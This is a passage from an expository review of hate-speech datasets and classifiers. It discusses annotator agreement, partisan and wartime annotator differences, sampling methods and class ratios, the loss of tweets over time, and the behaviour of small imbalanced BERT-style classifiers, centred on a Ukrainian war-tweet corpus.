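Whether disagreement is a problem depends on what the labels are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one written rule, so a disagreement means that somebody made a mistake or that the rule has a gap. This suits a platform that wants a classifier to enforce its policy. In descriptive annotation, each person gives a personal view. Low agreement may then be the main finding for a researcher who wants to know which posts offend whom.

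One experiment compared descriptive and prescriptive annotation on 200 tweets from Davidson's corpus, with 60 annotators in three groups of 20. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group judged whether each tweet met the criteria in detailed guidelines. A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

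| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did no better than asking for opinions. Stetsenko intended her approach to be prescriptive, but her four criteria are closer in length to a short definition than to detailed guidelines, which may explain much of the disagreement in her first round. Her kappa was still higher than the descriptive group's 0.20, although her volunteers probably agreed slightly less often. The descriptive group's votes were more lopsided, so agreement expected by chance was about 67%, and the group's actual agreement of 74% was only slightly higher.

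Guidelines that produce high agreement can still reflect one side's view. *HQP* (2023), a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine, told annotators to count misinformation as propaganda only if it favoured the Russian government. The rule suited the dataset's purpose, but annotators who followed it perfectly would label Ukrainian propaganda as not propaganda, and anyone who reused the labels without reading the instructions would be misled.

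### Why agreement is easy on ordinary tweets

Tonneau and colleagues used the prescriptive approach for HateDay, with three annotators for each language or country. Before the main task, each annotator labelled 100 posts from existing hate speech datasets, and each team repeated the exercise until its alpha reached 0.7. All three annotators then chose the same label for 93.4% of the random tweets.

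The 93.4% unanimity is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because only about 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. Three people who each marked a random 0.7% as hateful, and ignored every other distinction, would all agree on 97.9% of them. HateDay also had an offensive label, which makes unanimity harder, so the level expected by chance depends on how often annotators used that label. If they used it for 3% of tweets, unanimity of 93.4% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.38. If they used it for 10%, the kappa would be about 0.77. The alpha of 0.7 from training doesn't carry over either, because hate is much more common in the older datasets than on ordinary Twitter.

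### Annotators' politics

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, five of which were anti-Black. Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44). Squaring these correlations shows that political leaning was associated with 14% of the variation between raters in offensiveness and 19% in racism. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs predicted the ratings better (−0.51 and −0.57). Raters' race had a smaller effect. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black raters averaged 3.85 and white raters 3.59.

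Five posts is a small sample, but in a second study 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Those with higher scores for racist beliefs still rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, but political leaning on its own no longer showed a clear association. Conservatives gave higher toxicity ratings to posts in African American English and to posts with swearing, so they were not uniformly more lenient. A researcher therefore cannot remove the effect by adjusting for each annotator's overall strictness.

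Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, studied 2,310 YouTube comments on American cable news, including 600 that mentioned abortion and 600 that mentioned guns. About 20 people labelled each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Hope vs. Hate*, looked for "hope speech", meaning comments that support a group, in this case LGBTQ+ people. One Democrat, one Republican and one independent labelled each of 3,750 comments as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. The table shows Cohen's kappa for each pair of political groups.

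| | General comments | Abortion | Guns | LGBTQ+ news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| Democrats and independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| Source | Weerasooriya and colleagues | same | same | Pofcher and colleagues |

In the last column, the gap between the most and least compatible parties is only 0.08. Each comment had one rater from each party, so the data cannot show how often two raters from the same party would have agreed. Much of the disagreement may come from individual differences unrelated to party. The disagreement still affected the classifiers. Pofcher and colleagues trained one model on each party's labels and ran all three on 150,000 new comments. The Democratic and independent models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67, and each agreed with the Republican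 model at about 0.57.

The other columns compare the majority votes of each party's raters. These votes agree less, although taking a majority should smooth out individual quirks and raise agreement. One possible reason is that Weerasooriya and colleagues deliberately included many general comments that split the existing classifiers. The figures near zero are harder to explain. The parties may have had almost nothing in common on guns and abortion, but kappa could also be near zero despite high raw agreement if both parties gave nearly every comment the same label, for the same reason as in HateDay.

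The raters also guessed what would offend people of other parties, which the researchers call vicarious offence. On the general comments, Democrats and independents agreed fairly well about what would offend Republicans (kappa 0.49), but their guesses matched Republicans' own answers less well (0.37 and 0.35). On abortion, independents and Republicans agreed more closely about what would offend Democrats (0.57), yet their guesses matched Democrats' own answers no better than chance. A moderation team made up of independents and Republicans would have looked consistent on that topic, but its agreement would not have shown that it knew which comments offended Democrats.

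### Annotators on opposite sides of a war

American partisans are a weak substitute for people whose countries are at war. There seems to be no published study in which Ukrainians and Russians, or Israelis and Palestinians, labelled the same posts for offensiveness. Such a study would be the most direct test of whether annotators excuse hostility from their own side, but it would be hard to run because annotators could face trouble at home for taking part.

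The existing datasets mostly use annotators from one side of the conflict, or outsiders. For *Sina at FigNews 2024* (2024), law students at Birzeit University in the West Bank labelled posts about the war in Gaza for bias and propaganda. One person labelled all 736 messages for *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram*, so agreement can't be measured. The annotators who labelled tweets as pro-Russian or pro-Ukrainian were students living in countries such as Britain and the United States. Their kappas were about 0.5, which suggests that living far from a war doesn't make posts about it easy to label.

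Ayele and colleagues came closer to a mixed group. Their 11 annotators were Amharic speakers from a range of ethnic and religious backgrounds, in a country where much of the hostility is ethnic. Five of them labelled each tweet. Kappa was 0.49, and all five agreed on 39% of tweets. But the kappa was calculated for all the annotators together, so it does not show whether they disagreed along ethnic lines.

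The most informative wartime study, *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025), collected 448 Arabic posts that users said Facebook had removed, most of them about the 2021 conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten annotators, all from Arab countries, judged whether each post broke Facebook's rules and whether they personally thought it should be removed. They agreed more about the rules (kappa 0.522) than about their personal opinions (0.366).

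Most of that gap comes from the chance correction. The annotators said a post broke the rules in 41% of judgements, but wanted it removed in only 29%. Given these rates, the kappas imply that two annotators agreed about 77% of the time when applying the rules and 74% when giving their own opinion. The rules therefore made less difference than the kappas suggest, and much less than in Röttger's experiment. Magdy and colleagues had also excluded anyone who scored below 80% on test posts with clear answers, so these annotators were already good at applying the rules to easy cases.

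Even when the annotators agreed, they could still be wrong about what Facebook's rules covered. Facebook removed a post praying for God's mercy on Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. None of the ten annotators personally wanted it removed, and the researchers suggest that they saw ordinary decency where Facebook saw praise for a terrorist. But the annotators did not excuse everything from their own side, as eight of the ten wanted "God damn the Jews" removed. Magdy and colleagues acknowledge that, without annotators from elsewhere, they cannot tell whether this disagreement with Facebook is specific to Arab users or common to users in general.

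Two other findings suggest that a mixed panel would disagree more than a one-sided one. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), annotators from different countries labelled 692 of 1,580 English posts (44%) differently, although their countries were not at war. Annotators also disagree more about posts that name a social group, and wartime posts often name national groups. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports an average disagreement score of 0.30 for posts that name a group and 0.13 for others, and *D3CODE* (2024) found a similar pattern across world regions. However, the 2021 study also found that annotators agreed more about hateful posts when those posts named a group, so they may disagree less about the worst posts than about borderline ones.

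### Keeping the disagreement

A majority vote gives a post the same label whether annotators split 8–7 or agree unanimously. Röttger and colleagues list several uses for the individual votes that this discards. The votes show which posts are clear and which are disputed, and they preserve minority views, which matter most when the minority is the group under attack. They can also help a researcher estimate how acceptable a decision would be to users. Some of the work Röttger and colleagues cite found that models trained on each annotator's labels separately predicted the majority label better than ordinary models did.

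The counterargument is that a moderator has to either leave a post up or take it down. If that decision depends on which annotator's opinion the model imitates, two users can post the same words and get different results. A written rule gives users a basis for appeal. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) therefore recommends prescriptive guidelines for moderation systems. Ratings of offensiveness may also be a poor guide to what should be removed. In the cable news study, each party's raters wanted to ban less than a quarter of the general comments they had called offensive.

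The reply seems right about the final moderation decision, but it doesn't justify deleting the votes. A team can apply one rule and still publish every annotator's label, with enough background information to compare groups without identifying anyone. Descriptive annotation on a larger scale is harder to justify for wartime posts, because a representative sample of opinion takes dozens or hundreds of readers per post, and Stetsenko was trying to spare people from reading them. But her 15 volunteers had already read the first 300 tweets. Publishing their 4,500 votes would not have required anyone to read more, and other researchers could have compared the volunteers in Ukraine with those abroad.

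## How posts are collected and where the class ratio comes from

About a quarter of the tweets in Stetsenko's corpus are offensive, but that figure does not reliably show how often Ukrainians were offensive on Twitter. Hostile posts are so rare in ordinary traffic that researchers who need a few hundred of them seldom sample at random. Instead, they search for slurs or hashtags, collect posts from places where they expect abuse, or use a classifier to pick out likely posts. The share of hostile posts in the finished dataset depends heavily on which method they use.

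### What random draws find

For *NAIJAHATE* (2024), Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues collected 2.2 billion tweets from accounts that gave a location in Nigeria. Annotators read a random sample of 30,000. About 48 of those tweets (0.16%) were hateful, and another 1.6% were offensive but not hateful.

Random draws elsewhere also found little hate. The average in HateDay, by Tonneau and colleagues, was 0.7%. In the 2026 audit, with its narrower definition, Tonneau and colleagues got an average of 0.29%, from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. That average comes from 240,000 tweets, 706 of them hateful. (The audit covered 540,000 tweets in all, but the rest were country samples or tweets that the team had picked for their popularity.)

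Popular tweets seem more likely to be hateful. For each language, the team also drew 15,000 tweets with probability proportional to the likes, replies and reposts they got in their first ten minutes. Going by the audit's counts, about 0.56% of these were hateful, nearly twice the rate among tweets in general. An estimate of prevalence therefore depends on whether the sample represents all tweets or favours those that get more engagement.

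None of these random samples covers Ukrainian. The HateDay tweets date from the day Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation, but the languages sampled did not include Ukrainian or Russian. Stetsenko's label is also broader than hate speech, so the fairest comparison is with hateful and offensive tweets combined. These made up less than 2% of the Nigerian sample, compared with 24.5% in her corpus. Wartime Twitter in Ukraine may well have been several times as hostile as Nigerian Twitter, but there seems to be no random sample that could confirm this.

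Such a sample would require too much reading for a researcher who wants to spare her volunteers. At the Nigerian rate, annotators would have to read about 28,000 tweets to find 500 that were hateful or offensive, and more than 300,000 to find 500 that were hateful.

### Keywords and slur lists

Searching for particular words leaves far fewer posts to read. According to *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024), Davidson's team searched for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hateful words and phrases. This helps to explain why so few of their tweets were neutral.

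The Nigerian project gives the most useful comparison of methods because Tonneau and colleagues tried several on the same collection of tweets. Their keyword list had 89 words associated with hate and 45 names for frequently targeted groups, such as the Fulani and the Igbo.

| How the team chose tweets | Tweets labelled | Hateful | Hateful tweets containing no listed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 1,607 | 33% | 7.5% |
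| Active learning | 2,405 | 25% | 72.5% |
| Highest scores from ten classifiers | 1,965 | 50% | 70.8% |
| Random draw | 29,999 | 0.16% | 93.8% |

The keyword search found many hateful tweets, but almost all of them contained the listed words, as expected. In the random sample, 94% of the hateful tweets contained none of those words. That percentage is based on only about 48 tweets, but even with a generous margin of error, the list would have missed most of the hate on Nigerian Twitter.

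Keyword lists also bring in harmless posts. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of a joke about a "white trash" music genre. Such posts are useful in training because they show a classifier neutral uses of hateful-looking words. Hateful posts that contain none of the listed words are the bigger loss, because nobody labels them or finds out that they are missing.

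A search using a long list of slurs can still return a low proportion of hateful posts. Before Myanmar's 2020 election, Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, recruited eight native Burmese speakers who lived in the country and followed its politics to help choose Facebook pages and label posts. Three of these experts reviewed the Burmese terms on Hatebase and removed 56 that would have matched too many harmless posts. Adding a second list from a local organisation gave the team 158 terms. A search of public social and political pages returned 43,996 posts, most of them duplicates. The experts labelled the 5,646 that remained after cleaning and found 225 hateful, or 4%.

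Part of the reason is that the guidelines excluded attacks on government policy and on the military, which is not a protected group. Training also made a large difference. In the first practice round, the eight experts labelled 100 posts each and marked an average of 36 as hateful, with individual totals from 10 to 76. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs with a trainer. By the fourth round, the average was 5. The posts changed from round to round, but the team had shuffled them beforehand, so most of the fall must come from the experts reading the rules more strictly. Without the practice rounds, the same search terms might have produced a dataset that was one-third hateful.

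Search terms can also distort a comparison between two sides. Grimminger and Klinger (2021), in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, collected 382,210 tweets from the weeks around the 2020 US election. They labelled 3,000 of them and counted 352 (11.7%) as hateful or offensive. Most of their search terms were candidates' names and campaign slogans, but four were insulting nicknames: Sleepy Joe, Slow Joe, Phony Kamala and Monster Kamala. They included no such nickname for Donald Trump or Mike Pence.

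Grimminger and Klinger also told annotators to treat name-calling as offensive, so a tweet that matched one of the nicknames was likely to be labelled hostile for that reason alone. Of the tweets that opposed Biden, 27% were hostile, compared with 19% of those that opposed Trump. They warn that their search terms may have affected the result. The nicknames could account for some or all of the gap, and they do not report the figures without the tweets that matched them.

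### Having a classifier choose the posts

Active learning can find hateful posts that a fixed keyword list misses. The Nigerian team first trained a classifier on its keyword sample and ran it on 100 million unlabelled tweets. Annotators labelled 100 tweets from the top tenth of the scores, and the team retrained the classifier with the new labels. After 25 rounds of this cycle, a quarter of the tweets collected this way were hateful, and nearly three quarters of those hateful tweets contained no word from the original list.

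This version selects posts that are probably hateful. Another version selects posts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. The classifier may learn more about borderline cases from those labels, but when hostile posts are very rare, it can end up with too few clear examples of them.

Rahman and colleagues used a related method called pooling. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five older datasets and ran them all on a large random collection of tweets. A tweet entered the pool if any classifier scored it above a threshold, and the team drew tweets from the pool at random for labelling. Of the labelled tweets, 14.1% were hateful. A lower threshold would have let in more varied posts and reduced that share, so the ratio depended partly on the threshold the team chose. When they later simulated active learning on the same labelled tweets, it found about 80%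 of the hateful ones with half the labelling effort.

Both methods still have the keyword problem, because several of the older datasets behind the pool came from keyword searches and the Nigerian classifier began with one. A form of hostility that every classifier scores low will stay out of the dataset however many rounds the team runs. In wartime, that could easily include politely worded calls for violence. Adding some randomly drawn posts to each round would at least give annotators a chance of finding them.

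### Choosing a forum, a room or a few accounts

Researchers can also collect everything from a place where they expect hostility, though the results are often less hostile than one might think. In *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018), only 11.3% of the labelled sentences were hateful, because even people with strong racist views mostly write about other subjects online.

In *Hate Speech Detection in Clubhouse*, Mansourifar, Shi and colleagues (2021) recorded more than 50 hours of discussion about Israel and the Palestinians in May 2021 from five rooms on Clubhouse, a live audio app. They used software to transcribe the recordings into more than 11,000 sentences. They labelled 468 sentences, 122 of them (26%) as hate speech, but do not explain how they chose the 468. If they searched the whole transcript and selected every hateful sentence, hate speech would make up about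 1% of all the sentences.

Moderators removed rude speakers from the rooms, so open abuse was rare and many of the sentences labelled hateful are politely worded. Some are hard to recognise as hate. One published example is an unfinished remark about "the Israeli people" that ends with "we can't hear you, you're cutting off."

A dataset can also depend on very few authors. About 31% of the tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset are racist or sexist, a share far from that in ordinary traffic and not typical of English datasets. Nine users wrote all 1,972 racist tweets, and Rahman and colleagues note that one user wrote 96% of those tweets. A classifier could do well on that class by learning one person's style. By comparison, the 2,043 tweets in Stetsenko's corpus come from 1,020 users.

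### The hashtags behind the Ukrainian war corpus

Stetsenko collected tweets by hashtag from Twitter's streaming service. Five of her ten main hashtags are pro-Ukrainian: RussiaIsATerroristState, BeBraveLikeUkraine, StandWithUkraine, GloryToUkraine and FreeLeopards. The other five refer to the war, Ukraine or Putin, and none is pro-Russian. She added a few general hashtags, such as Ukraine and Russia, to get more tweets. She kept only tweets in Ukrainian and excluded replies and retweets.

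This gave her 5,000 tweets. Some were in Russian or Belarusian despite the language filter, some were duplicates, usually from bots, and some had nothing to do with the war. After she removed these, 2,043 were left. She does not say how many she removed for each reason.

The biggest omission is pro-Russian speech. Someone who supported the invasion had little reason to use most of these hashtags and would probably have written in Russian. The corpus therefore can't have many attacks on Ukrainians for resisting, or threats against them. Because the abuse comes mostly from one side, a classifier can easily confuse hostility with stance.

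The rule against replies removed most arguments between users. It would discard more than half of ordinary Twitter traffic, since 57% of the tweets in the eight languages in the 2026 audit were replies. People usually insult each other directly in replies. In the tweets that Stetsenko kept, people mostly address the public and use a hashtag to help strangers find them. Her language filter also excluded many Ukrainians' tweets about the war because, as she noticed, they tended to write in English to reach Western readers.

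A hashtag that calls Russia a terrorist state attracts angry users, which presumably raised the share of offensive posts, while excluding replies probably lowered it. Without a comparison sample, we can't tell which effect was larger.

Labelling may also have affected the class ratio. About 40% of the 300 tweets in the first round were labelled offensive. If those labels were not changed later, only about 22% of the other 1,743 were. That gap is much too large to be chance if the first 300 were selected at random, but Stetsenko does not say how she selected them. Either they were unusually hostile, or the volunteers applied the offensive label more freely than it was applied in later rounds, when a model proposed the labels. In the second case, the overall offensive share of 24.5% depends on the labelling method as well as on the hashtags.

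### Conflict and election datasets compared

| Posts | Labelled | Hostile share | What counts as hostile | How the team found them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, Facebook (Nkemelu and colleagues) | 5,646 | 4% | Hate speech | Slur list, public pages |
| US election, Twitter (Grimminger and Klinger) | 3,000 | 12% | Hateful or offensive | Names, slogans, nicknames |
| War in Ukraine, Twitter (Stetsenko) | 2,043 | 24.5% | Offensive | Hashtags |
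| Israel and the Palestinians, Clubhouse (Mansourifar and colleagues) | 468 | 26% | Hate speech | Five audio rooms |
| Ethiopia, Twitter (Ayele and colleagues) | 8,300 | 50% | Hate speech | Hateful words, tense periods |
| Israel and Palestine, YouTube (Hofmann and colleagues) | 944 | 64.5% | Hate, insults or profanity | Comments on German news videos |

These shares are a poor basis for ranking the conflicts. The lowest is from Myanmar, where United Nations investigators had found that hate speech on Facebook played a significant role in the violence against the Rohingya. The highest is from the most recent dataset, published in 2025, and is partly due to the wide range of posts its label covers.

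### Why datasets shrink

Twitter's terms did not allow researchers to publish the text of tweets, so most released only ID numbers and labels. Anyone using such a dataset has to download each tweet from the platform again, and cannot retrieve those that are no longer available. In the 2026 audit, 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared after five months, because the platform had suspended the account or because the platform or the author had deleted the tweet.

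Losing tweets probably changes the class ratio only slightly. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that hateful tweets disappeared only about 2.6 percentage points more often than other tweets. At the rates they estimate, Stetsenko's corpus would shrink to about 400 offensive and 1,270 neutral tweets, and the offensive share would fall from 24.5% to 23.9%. The loss of 100 offensive examples would matter more, since she had only 500. Two teams that download the same corpus a year apart will also get different tweets, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

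Older datasets have had more time to lose posts. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tried to locate the users whose tweets appear in public hate speech datasets, but recovered some location data for only 41% of the English tweet IDs. Some of the remaining tweets were still online but had no location, so fewer than 59% had disappeared. Whole datasets also disappear, and the researchers could not obtain half of the Indonesian datasets they identified or 38% of the Portuguese ones.

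Even posts that are still online are now hard to recover because platforms have restricted access. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023. Nkemelu's team got its Burmese posts through CrowdTangle, a Facebook service whose terms barred the team from sharing them. Meta shut CrowdTangle down in 2024. The team could publish its guidelines and word list, but other researchers can't check its 225 hateful posts.

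Posts that disappear before collection are a separate problem because they never enter a dataset. Researchers who search an archive months later miss whatever moderators have already removed, which may include the worst threats. The HateDay tweets largely avoid this because the original collectors saved them about ten minutes after posting. Magdy's team instead asked users for posts that Facebook had removed. Stetsenko offers a partial remedy by giving the text of the tweets to academics who ask, on condition that they do not pass it on. This protects the privacy of the people who wrote the tweets better than open publication would, and it keeps deleted tweets available for as long as someone answers the requests.

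## Training on few and unevenly divided examples

Stetsenko had 300 hand-labelled tweets for her first models. She trained on 240 and kept 60 for testing. About 60% of the tweets were neutral, so the models had roughly 96 offensive examples to learn from. An encoder of BERT's size has about 100 million parameters to adjust, which is more than 400,000 per training tweet.

### How a model can memorise 240 tweets

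The final layer alone could fit all the training labels. If the encoder stays fixed, each tweet keeps the same 768 summary numbers, and each training tweet gives one equation for the layer's weights and constant. That makes 240 equations with 769 unknowns. A system with so many more unknowns than equations almost always has a solution, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. The main exception is a pair of identical tweets with opposite labels. A perfect score on the training tweets is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about hostility.

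Training produces such settings because it makes any change that lowers the penalty, including relying on coincidences such as a town's name that appears only in hostile posts. In a large collection, neutral posts about the same town would soon correct the mistake. A set of 240 tweets may contain none, so the model continues to treat the name as a sign of hostility.

Stetsenko's models also added more new weights than a single final layer would. She added a BiLSTM, a set of layers that reads the tokens in both directions, to Ukrainian versions of two BERT-like encoders, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. She also tried ELECTRA with a simpler dense layer that takes in the numbers for all the tokens at once. She suspected the BiLSTM of overfitting and switched to the dense layer for the next round. By the settings in her appendix, however, the BiLSTM adds about 1.35 million new weights, while the dense layer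 adds 98,304 for every token position and so has more than the BiLSTM from 14 tokens, the length of a short tweet.

These models may have had too little training to memorise much. Three passes through 240 tweets in batches of 16 make only 45 updates.

### Why predictions drift towards the larger class

The total penalty over the training posts is the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

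where yᵢ is 1 for a hostile post and 0 for a neutral one, and pᵢ is the model's score. Early in training the model can hardly tell posts apart and gives them all about the same score, p. With n₁ hostile posts and n₀ neutral ones, the loss is then

L = −n₁ ln p − n₀ ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = n₁ / (n₁ + n₀), the share of hostile posts. With 96 offensive and 144 neutral tweets, every tweet scores 0.40, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the model labels all of them neutral.

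Training quickly moves the scores to 0.40, the share of tweets that are offensive. Each tweet pushes z, the number that the sigmoid turns into the score p, up or down in proportion to yᵢ − p, where yᵢ is 1 for an offensive tweet and 0 for a neutral one. When every score is 0.5, the 96 offensive tweets push z up by 0.5 each and the 144 neutral ones push it down by 0.5 each, a net downward push of 24. The pushes cancel when p reaches 0.40, because 96 × 0.6 equals 144 × 0.4. After that, the model can lower the loss only by finding differences between the tweets, which takes longer.

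A score of 0.40 is the correct probability for a post when the model has learned nothing that distinguishes it from other posts. Majority collapse happens when training stops before the model has learned enough to raise the scores of many posts from 0.40 to above 0.5. The rarer the hostile class, the lower its posts' scores start and the more they must rise to pass 0.5.

A classifier can favour the majority class even when the dataset is larger. In *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet*, Alothman, Benhidour and Kerrache (2025) trained models on 13,240 of Zampieri's English tweets, a third of them offensive. BERT flagged only 35% of the offensive test tweets and 2% of the neutral ones. XLNet, an encoder of the same size with a different pretraining method, flagged 78% and 18%. Their accuracies were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.81. *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate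 Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns of the same skew towards the non-hateful class in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters.

### The first round of the Ukrainian war corpus

A poor test result can have at least three causes, and they need different remedies.

| Problem | On training posts | On new posts |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | High scores | Much lower scores |
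| Majority collapse | Nearly everything labelled neutral | Nearly everything labelled neutral |
| Too small a test set | No particular pattern | Scores change a lot with the choice of test posts |

Stetsenko writes that the neutral majority makes her models prone to overfitting, but an uneven sample mainly encourages a model to label nearly everything as the majority class. These are her results for all three rounds, with recall on the offensive class first, then on the neutral class.

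| Model | Round 1 (300 tweets) | Round 2 (1,000 tweets) | Round 3 (2,043 tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, multilingual | 0.20 / 0.95 | Dropped | Dropped |
| RoBERTa with BiLSTM | 0.86 / 0.62 | 0.59 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.95 |
| ELECTRA with dense layer | 0.83 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.90 |
| ELECTRA with BiLSTM | 0.71 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.66 / 0.96 |

DistilBERT, a reduced version of BERT that covers 104 languages, seems to have defaulted mostly to the majority class, non-offensive tweets. At those rates, it flagged about 7 of the 60 test tweets, although about 24 were offensive. Stetsenko trained it in larger batches, which gave it only 32 updates, so it may have learned little beyond the class ratio. She had expected it to do badly because Ukrainian was only one of its many languages.

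Stetsenko reports that three of the four models overfitted in this round. That may be true, but she gives no scores on the training tweets, and readers cannot confirm it from test recall alone. RoBERTa and ELECTRA with the dense layer wrongly flagged more than a third of the neutral tweets, which could come from overfitting, too little training or an unrepresentative set of test tweets. By contrast, Hofmann and colleagues report both training accuracy (77.5%) and test accuracy (73.9%) for their classifier of German YouTube comments.

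The test set is also too small to rank the models. A recall of 0.83 on 24 offensive tweets means 20 caught and 4 missed. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion r measured on n cases:

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96, a constant unrelated to the classifier's z. For 20 out of 24, the interval runs from 0.64 to 0.93. ELECTRA with BiLSTM caught about 17 tweets, three fewer than the other model, which gives a recall of 0.71 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.85.

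The neutral recall scores of 0.62 and 0.63 cannot both come from the same 36 neutral test tweets, because one tweet changes recall by 0.028. The models may have been tested on different tweets, or the scores may be averages over batches. Either would weaken the comparison further.

### What happened by the third round

By the third round, Stetsenko had 2,043 labelled tweets, a fifth of which gives a test set of about 100 offensive and 309 neutral tweets. Her table has a column headed "F1 Macro", but in the text she describes the same kind of score as F1 on the offensive class. The recalls are enough to work out which label is correct. For ELECTRA with the dense layer, they imply that 73 offensive tweets were flagged correctly and about 31 neutral tweets were flagged wrongly. Offensive F1 is then 2 × 73 / (100 + 104) = 0.72. Neutral F1 is 0.91, so macro F1 would be 0.81.

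| Model, round 3 | F1 in her table | Offensive F1, recomputed | Macro F1, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with BiLSTM | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| ELECTRA with dense layer | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| ELECTRA with BiLSTM | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The column clearly contains offensive F1, so anyone who took the heading literally would conclude that her models were about ten points worse than they were. The first-round figures are harder to explain. DistilBERT's is 0.35, which matches neither measure. With a recall of 0.20, its offensive F1 could be at most 0.33, even with perfect precision, and its macro F1 would be about 0.54.

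Offensive recall fell between the first round and the third, from 0.86 to 0.60 for RoBERTa, from 0.83 to 0.73 for ELECTRA with the dense layer and from 0.71 to 0.66 for ELECTRA with BiLSTM, so Stetsenko's conclusion that every model improved is only partly right. Meanwhile, the neutral share of the data rose from about 60% to 75.5%, and neutral recall rose to 0.90 or more. Training with cross-entropy would produce this pattern. The offensive score for an uninformative tweet dropped from 0.40 to 0.245, so an offensive tweet needed stronger evidence to reach 0.5.

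The change in class ratio is probably only part of the explanation, because the later test tweets were different and many of their labels began as a model's suggestions. The ranking is also still uncertain, since ELECTRA with the dense layer caught only about seven more of the 100 offensive tweets than ELECTRA with BiLSTM, and their intervals overlap (0.64 to 0.81 and 0.56 to 0.75). Both models presumably labelled the same tweets, so the number on which they disagreed would allow a more precise comparison, but the paper does not report it.

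### How much depends on the random seed

A second source of noise is the training run itself. The final layer starts from random weights, and the training program shuffles the posts. A number called the seed fixes both. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, trained BERT 2,100 times on four English tasks, varying only the seeds. On the three smaller tasks, with 2,500 to 8,600 training examples, the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.06 and 0.10. On the fourth, with 67,000 examples, it was 0.003. Some runs on the smaller tasks produced models that almost always chose the most frequent label.

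Researchers commonly blamed small datasets for these failures. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, tested that explanation by cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples each. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed. When they trained for as many updates as on the full dataset, the failures almost disappeared, although having fewer examples still lowered average performance. In the failed runs, the corrections reaching the lower layers shrank almost to zero, and the training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from giving every example a score of 0.5.

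Their remedy was to take small training steps, particularly at the start, and to make 20 passes through the data instead of three. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy over 25 random seeds rose from 50.9% to 67.3%. The first figure was below the 53% that a program would get by always giving the more common answer.

This may explain DistilBERT's result, since 32 updates is very few compared with the 189 that three passes through even the 1,000-example datasets took. But Mosbach and colleagues saw failures only in BERT's large version, which has 340 million parameters, and found the base version stable. Stetsenko could have tested the explanation by training for longer and repeating each run with several seeds.

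In Mosbach's experiments, training for longer did not make overfitting worse, and accuracy on new examples held up even when the training loss was almost zero. That finding may not carry over to Stetsenko's first round, where two volunteers agreed on a tweet's label only about 70% of the time. A model that reproduced every training label would also reproduce many doubtful ones. A sensible approach would be to train for longer but check the model on held-back tweets after each pass.

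Random seeds also affect which posts a classifier flags. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained a large RoBERTa model with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. One task was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy on it averaged 68.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, but two runs gave different answers to 21% of the examples on average. If a moderation classifier behaved like this, retraining it could change whose posts are removed without changing its overall accuracy much. Results tended to vary less between seeds when training sets were larger, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

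### Copying and deleting posts

The simplest correction for class imbalance is to change the training set. Undersampling deletes posts from the larger class, and oversampling copies posts from the smaller one. To balance Stetsenko's full corpus, a researcher could delete 1,043 neutral tweets or use each offensive tweet about 3.1 times:

n₀ / n₁ = 1,543 / 500 = 3.09

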